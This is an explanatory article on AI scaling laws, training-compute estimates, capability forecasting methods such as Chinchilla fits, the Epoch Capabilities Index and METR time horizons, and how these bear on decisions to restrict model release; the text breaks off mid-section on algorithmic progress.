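# Scaling laws and decisions to restrict the release of AI models

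## Scaling laws, training compute and ways to release a model

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the size of the model, the amount of training data or the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers find a scaling law by training many small models, measuring the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. Companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, extend the curve to larger sizes to plan training runs that cost millions of dollars and that they can usually afford only once.

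Scaling curves also come up in discussions of whether to release a model. Larger models have tended to be more capable, and some capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, help attackers as well as defenders. If researchers can forecast how capabilities will grow, a developer or a government might use the forecast to decide whether to withhold a model, delay it or limit who can use it. Whether the forecasts are good enough for such decisions depends first on what they measure.

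### From pretraining to use

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model on text split into billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

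The pretraining loss is the model's average error when predicting the next token in text it has not seen before. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 7 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

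After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers add a second stage called post-training. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of post-training, using examples of good answers and tuning on human preferences, and reports strong improvements in coding and reasoning. Another common method is reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good outputs, such as correct answers to mathematics problems.

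Inference, the use of the finished model, also takes computation, and the amount can vary. A model that writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers uses more and often solves harder problems. The classic scaling laws describe only pretraining, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computation during inference, rather than from larger models alone.

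### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out an estimate that the field still uses. To process one token, a model with N parameters uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. In training, the program must also work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations again, 4N. The sum is 6N per token. Over D tokens, training compute C is

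C ≈ 6ND

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 release, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, one chip would have needed more than 3,800 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP according to the table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), so Meta's model used about 120 times as much. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown roughly fourfold per year since 2010.

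The 6ND estimate is accurate for ordinary models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations of six models in detail and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active parameters, as the data-curation paper *UberWeb* (2026) explains. Trinity Large, one of the models in that paper's table, has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would make the estimate about 30 times too high.

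### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law in each of three resources, the number of parameters (N), the amount of training data (D) and the amount of compute (C), as long as the other two were not in short supply. Under a power law, multiplying the resource by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Loss was proportional to N^-0.076, to D^-0.095 and, when the compute budget was used in the best way, to C^-0.050. The trends held over several orders of magnitude, and the shape of the model (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) had little effect on loss.

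This regularity makes forecasting possible, but the loss falls slowly with scale. Doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss through compute alone would take about a million times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised using most of any increase in training compute (C) for a larger model, with the number of parameters (N) growing as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens (D) only as C^0.27. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

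Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion about how to divide compute between model size and data. They traced the lowest loss that any run reached for each amount of compute, found the best model size for each of nine fixed amounts of compute, and fitted a single formula to all the runs. All three methods showed that the best model size and the best amount of data each grow roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model and the dataset each about 3.2 times larger, whereas the older advice was 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla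 scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, but did worse than Gopher on four of the subjects, including college mathematics.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the earlier study's training schedule, which was not adapted to the length of each run. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the earlier study left out embedding parameters (those that turn tokens into numbers) and used small models, in which these parameters make up a large share of the total. Simulating these two choices with the Chinchilla formula gives an exponent close to the earlier study's 0.73. The earlier law therefore fitted its own data very well but led to poor choices at scales a few orders of magnitude larger.

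The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. Text is not fully predictable, because a sentence can continue in more than one way, and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. The second term is what a finite model adds to the loss, and the third is what finite data adds. For Chinchilla these terms are 0.083 and 0.163, which makes a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly so that N and D each grow by a factor of 3.16, reduces them to 0.056 and 0.118 and the loss to about 1.86. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.5. The loss has fallen by under 4%, or by 29% of the part that training can remove. The formula does not predict which new abilities the model gains.

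Later work has corrected the numbers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a figure in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The paper had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to inflate the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The same fault produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The refitted law is

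L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The practical advice still holds, because the refit gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla had, while the faulty fit implied about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a second reconstruction, from 115 points, that also supports equal scaling and finds the published precision far too high. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

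Forecasts of loss are less robust. The refitted law predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 for the tenfold larger run. The original formula predicts 1.86 for that larger run, but under the refitted law a developer would need on the order of a thousand times Chinchilla's compute to reach it. The gap in compute is so large because loss falls slowly as compute increases.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that scaling formulas can fit the same training runs about equally well and still give very different long-range predictions. They took four published sets of runs and looked for formulas that matched each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, the highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arises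 because the standard procedure misses the best fit, but on artificial data, two formulas within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. At the historical rate, training compute grows 300-fold in about four years. A company planning its next model usually extrapolates over a shorter distance, where the predictions diverge less. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a government that wants to know what models will look like several years out.

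Developers also depart from the optimal ratio on purpose, because it minimises loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than the optimum, using about 15 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model, or close to 1,900 per parameter. By 6ND that is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23. The refitted formula predicts a slightly worse loss for such a model, about 2.02, but generating each token takes about a ninth as much compute as it does with Chinchilla. Two models with similar training compute can therefore differ a good deal in running costs and in the hardware they need, which matters once the weights are public.

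### Forms of release

Developers can choose how much access to give to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels, from fully closed to fully open. To discuss restriction, this section groups them into four forms, listed below in order of openness.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Yes |
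| Selected users | Chosen customers, researchers or testers, normally through the developer's servers | Yes, by ending their access |
| Monitored service for all | Anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface | Yes, by changing the service or closing it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters | No |

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can watch for suspicious activity, limit the number of requests, update the filters or shut the model down. It loses all of these controls if it releases the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that people who download a model can copy it, modify it, train it further and pass it on without the original developer seeing any of it. Open weights also make safeguards easier to remove. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*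 (2026), the remaining controls lie mainly with others, such as the platforms that distribute models, which could check who their customers are.

Open weights let outside researchers study a model in depth and let people without a large budget build on it. Solaiman stresses that closed release concentrates power in the few companies able to train such models.

The line between reversible and irreversible releases is somewhat less clear than the table suggests. Some developers let only approved researchers download the weights, but Solaiman calls this restriction unreliable because recipients can share the files. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Even when a model is only hosted, other developers can train their own models on its outputs, a technique known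 as distillation, which can give those models some of the original's abilities. They keep these abilities after the original service closes.

A restriction can also be temporary. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and observes what happens between steps. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records widely varying delays. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model in 2019, while Meta published the Llama 3.1 weights on the day of the announcement. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot opened a hosted service for Kimi K3 at once and released the weights eleven days later.

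A developer who starts with a hosted service can publish the weights later, but cannot withdraw them once they are published. Under uncertainty, this favors starting with a hosted service. The strength of this argument depends on what users lose by waiting and on whether someone else publishes a comparable model in the meantime.

### From compute to a restriction

The case for restricting release on the strength of scaling laws has five steps:

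1. More training compute lowers a model's loss.
2. Lower loss brings new or stronger abilities.
3. Some of these abilities enable serious harm.
4. Developers or outside testers can foresee the point at which such abilities appear, or can detect them when they do.
5. Restricting release then prevents enough harm to be worth its cost.

Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of compute in regulation, describe the first part of this chain. They write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Since none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Correlations also do not necessarily carry through a chain. If A correlates with B at 0.7, and B with C at 0.7, A and C may still be uncorrelated. Evidence for each link therefore does not establish that models with more compute are more dangerous, and that relationship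 has to be tested directly.

Experiments show that loss falls regularly as compute increases, with known exponents, though predictions can be wrong about how much it falls and how far the trend continues. The link from loss to abilities is looser, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, while particular abilities may improve steadily, get worse for a time or seem to appear suddenly ("emergent abilities"). The link from abilities to harm depends on factors outside computer science. Heim and Koessler point out that the risk depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well a society copes with attacks and failures. A model's abilities also differ from its tendencies. Hoffmann and colleagues had Chinchilla and Gopher each write 25,000 passages without a prompt and found practically no difference in toxicity, although Chinchilla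 had the lower loss.

A developer that can reliably detect a dangerous ability in a finished model does not need a scaling law to decide whether to release it, because it can test the model. Forecasts are more useful before the model exists. They can help a company decide when to schedule its tests, how strong its security must be before training begins and how much time it has to build safeguards. Heim and Koessler count it among the main advantages of compute that a regulator can know in advance how much will be used. They want compute to serve as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, with capability tests then determining which measures apply, and they read the compute thresholds in American and European rules as mostly fitting that role.

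Testing for dangerous abilities is less effective as a safeguard when a model's weights are released, because testers can use only the methods available at the time, while people who download the model can keep improving it. If better post-training brings out a dangerous ability a year later, the provider of a hosted model can respond, but the publisher of open weights cannot.

Deciding whether a restriction is worthwhile requires comparing its benefits with its drawbacks, and scaling laws don't measure either. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. A very capable model may add little risk if an equally capable one is already available for download, while a weaker model may add a lot if it is the first that anyone can run without supervision. A particular restriction could therefore achieve nothing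 even if the earlier steps are all true. Conversely, a model that plainly helps novices make a weapon is a candidate for restriction regardless of its training compute or whether anyone predicted that ability.

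## How well scale predicts what a model can do

Before a model exists, people can try to forecast its pretraining loss, its average score over many benchmarks, or its success at a particular task, such as writing code that breaks into a web browser. Forecasts have been most accurate for loss and least accurate for particular tasks, which release decisions usually depend on.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

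OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecasts of this kind. For loss, the company trained a series of smaller models by the same methods, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this curve to their final losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI extended the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very close.

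This is consistent with Mlodozeniec and Frei's widely differing estimates, which were of the compute needed to reach a given loss. The loss at a given amount of compute is much easier to predict. OpenAI's task was also easier because it held its methods fixed and changed only the scale.

The company then tried to forecast something closer to an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted the formula

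−mean[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its predictions before training ended. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI shows in a chart, were very accurate. Those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

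OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of all six groups. If small models never solve a problem, nobody can estimate their pass rate on it, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The method therefore forecasts growth in abilities that small models already have to some degree. A large model would be most likely to show new abilities on the problems that OpenAI omitted.

Extrapolation from smaller models failed on some tasks. One task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also published no advance forecast for the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's forecasting because the company withheld GPT-4's size and training compute.

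### Emergent abilities

A year earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, had described the same contrast between loss and particular abilities. GPT-3's loss falls smoothly from its smallest version to its largest, but its skill at adding three-digit numbers improves abruptly. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues worried that companies have an incentive to pay for larger models because smooth loss curves make them confident the models will be better, even though they don't know which abilities the models will have or which of those could do harm.

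*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance even at their largest sizes. PaLM, a Google model trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, scored above chance, though a forecaster might reasonably have concluded from the GPT-3 and Chinchilla results that scale did not help.

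Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. A test that demands an exact match gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability p^20, which is about 1% when p is 0.80, 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. As the accuracy of single steps improves gradually, the share of tasks completed stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

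The evidence for this explanation is good. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics that mark an answer as either right or wrong. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens differed from the correct answer, the jump became a gradual improvement. With larger test sets, they found that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few right. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric. They did not claim that real jumps never happen.

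Even when a smooth trend lies behind a jump, a regulator still needs to forecast the all-or-nothing metric, because a 20-step attack that fails at step 19 is a failed attack. Forecasting it from the smooth trend requires a very precise estimate of the per-step accuracy of a model that nobody has trained. If that estimate is 0.95, give or take 0.02, the success rate could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. Real tasks complicate the forecast further because they have no fixed number of equally hard steps, and a model may notice a mistake and repair it. Attackers can also try again, and over ten independent attempts, a 12% chance of success becomes a 73% chance of at least one success.

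The smooth trend helps a developer that measures it. Testers who record how far a model gets through a long task may see it approaching completion, while testers who record only finished tasks see scores of zero until late in the trend.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the benchmark scores of about a hundred existing models instead of training new ones. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, report that Ruan's team found that a single combined score, the first principal component, accounts for around 80% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues assumed that such combined scores rise with the logarithm of compute, at a different rate for each family of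 models, and that success on a given task rises with these scores along an S-shaped curve. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the performance of stronger ones well, even on several tasks that others had called emergent. They also predicted how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, which is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running commands.

Pimpale and colleagues point out a practical drawback of the method, which is that a forecaster has to run several benchmarks on a new family of models before making predictions about it. The method is therefore less useful to a government asking about models that nobody has started to train than to a developer that has already trained the smaller members of a family.

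In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published experiments on 46 tasks and got less encouraging results. On 18 of the tasks (39%), performance, after a simple transformation, improved along a straight line as loss fell. On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could turn one pattern into another. The results probably differ from Ruan's partly because Ruan's team predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, which have much in common with the target, whereas Lourie and colleagues predicted performance from loss.

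Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from scale because they depend on the probabilities that a model gives to the wrong answers. Another team led by Schaeffer showed this with five families of models and twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The probability of the correct answer changes fairly predictably with compute. But a model gets a question right only if that probability is higher than the probability of each wrong answer, and those also change with scale. For example, a small model might give 10% to the correct answer and 5% to the most tempting wrong one, while a larger model gives 20% and 25%. The larger model would get the question wrong, even though its higher probability for the correct answer counts as an improvement in pretraining loss.

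Pimpale and colleagues measured the errors of six forecasting methods by testing them on models already released. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. Two methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score. That measure was either the first principal component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points, over six benchmarks, for the best models of their time.

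| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| By way of the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An eight-point error is tolerable for planning but large for a rule that takes effect at a particular score. The figures are rough because only a few models in each group were at the frontier.

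Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Arena ratings to forecast how well agents would perform. They predicted that by January 2026, agents with a simple set-up would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and the best-tuned agents would solve 87%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the second forecast was probably a few points too high, which is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead. Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, made a larger difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public set-up, so forecasters have to specify which kind of set-up they are assuming.

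### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so outside forecasters often plot ability against release date instead. A widely used measure for this purpose is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

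score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models share some benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

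Although the calculation uses neither dates nor compute, the capability of the best models rose along a fairly straight line. It increased by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028 and converted the result into the length of software task that a model could complete half the time. They got 17 weeks of human work, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, so even if the trend holds, the forecast three years ahead is uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

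The trend had already changed once. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, at roughly the same time as the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A straight line from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 (118.6) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 would have put the best model at about 137 by November 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month. Measurement error does not explain the gap, because the line reaches only 146 even with GPT-3.5 at the bottom of its uncertainty range.

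In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Epoch AI has also changed the statistics behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so older and newer scores may not be strictly comparable.

Whether progress has sped up a second time is disputed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic in autumn 2026. Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Someone looking only at public models could instead see a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and otherwise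 steady progress. A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration imply very different scores a year later. Mowshowitz argues that scores for unreleased models rule out the single jump. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

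### Trends over time and laws in compute

A scaling law predicts the approximate loss a developer will get from given methods and a given amount of compute. A trend over time combines everything that has changed from year to year, including compute, training methods, post-training and the amount of reasoning models do when people use them. Extrapolating the trend works as long as the combined pace of these changes stays the same. A regulator cannot use it to predict what a particular training run will produce, or what would happen if compute stopped growing.

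This difference probably explains why release date worked better than training compute in the two-stage methods that Pimpale and colleagues tested. Later models usually have both more compute and better methods. For example, Llama 3 8B is close to the older Chinchilla in training compute and predicted loss, but it scores 117 on the ECI, compared with 111 for Chinchilla. The uncertainty ranges for these scores overlap widely, however.

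A government that uses a time trend to predict when models will gain an ability, and then converts that date into a compute threshold, assumes that the relation between compute and ability stays fixed. A rule based on that threshold could also change the trend, for example by discouraging investment in larger models.

### What a point on the index means

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has shown that a one-point rise on a capability index always stands for the same improvement in ability, in the way that a rise of one degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. A small step on a benchmark may be a large step in what a model can do in the world, or the reverse. If so, people cannot use these measures to establish that AI is improving exponentially or has slowed down.

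In the model of Ho and colleagues, a unit has an exact meaning, but only in terms of test performance. On WinoGrande, their reference benchmark, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7, which would raise a score from 50% to 63%. On a benchmark with a slope three times as steep, the same gain would raise it from 50% to 84%. Another scale could keep all the models in the same order but turn the straight line into a curve, so an "acceleration" depends partly on the choice of scale.

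The objection applies less to rankings, since Lewis accepts that a model with higher scores is generally the better one. A developer could therefore run new tests on any model that scores higher on an index than the last one it examined. But it could not conclude that a model is still ten points short of a dangerous ability unless someone had established the score at which that ability appears.

### METR's time horizons

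METR measures a model's ability in terms of the time a skilled person needs for a task, using a procedure described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

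The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes people, not how long a model works on it. A model also doesn't succeed half the time on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

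In March 2025, METR's data showed that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new and harder set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours. Over two years, the older rate would multiply the horizon by about 11 and the newer one by about 100.

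METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measurements are especially weak for long tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the others. By May it was warning that the set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

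Progress may also be uneven even when the doubling time is constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

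Forecasters who know these data well have guessed both too high and too low. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought very fast progress in 2025 plausible, with a horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by early March Cotra had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours looks closer to her first forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it does not show which forecast was better.

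Long horizons on METR's tasks also do not carry over directly to ordinary work. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, with clear goals that a program can check, and that the people it times have little background knowledge of the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published for their internal research tasks. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A horizon on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence about messy projects of the same length, including criminal ones. The gap does not mean that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the kinds of work differ.

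### Forecasting dangerous abilities

The evidence is thinnest for the abilities that would justify a restriction. Pimpale and colleagues forecast performance on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity exercises, and METR's tasks include some cybersecurity work. Both cover skills that an attacker needs, but an exercise with a known solution is easier to score than an attack on a defended network. Testing whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon may require human volunteers and laboratory time. Researchers can run only a few such studies, but they need many data points to establish a trend.

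Many early results will be zeros, which contain little information. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard. OpenAI's method for HumanEval could not handle problems that small models never solve. Ho and colleagues' method can include them, but they warn that it probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which almost every model does badly. A forecast based on such a benchmark would tend to predict the dangerous ability too late.

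An accurate forecast of a model's benchmark scores would not show whether the model will be dangerous. A model that completes 30% of a set of hacking exercises may be useless to a criminal, or it may already be good enough for one who can pay for many attempts. Someone has to determine which scores correspond to real danger separately for each kind of harm.

Tests can show what a particular model can do, but the results may come after the model is released. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test at Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3, which anyone could already download, wrote working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

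OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If developers published registered forecasts of dangerous abilities with the later test results, regulators would have an error rate for the predictions that matter most to them. The error rates that Pimpale and colleagues calculate are for general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

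## What training compute leaves out

Scaling laws describe the effect of changing the amount of computation while a developer's methods stay fixed. But developers change their methods all the time, so the gap in ability between two models with equal training compute can amount to years of progress. This gap comes from better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning, the computation a model uses when it runs, and distillation, which is training on a stronger model's outputs.

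### Better pretraining methods

A better method reaches the same loss with fewer operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two examples of large improvements. In 2017 and 2018, developers replaced LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, with the Transformer, which processes all of a passage's tokens in parallel during training. In 2022, after the Chinchilla result, they corrected the balance between parameters and training data.

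The refitted Chinchilla law can be used to estimate the second gain. Gopher had too many parameters for its data, and its predicted loss under the law is about 2.00. A model with a balance of parameters and data like Chinchilla's would reach the same loss with about 43% of Gopher's compute, so correcting the balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.3. The reduction would be greater for a larger run, because the gap between the older recommended balance and the best one widens as compute grows.

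Many algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, for example, widens in larger runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. An estimate of algorithmic progress therefore depends partly on the size of the models in the data.

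Ho and colleagues estimated the combined effect of all such changes from their capability scores. They assumed that for any fixed method

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

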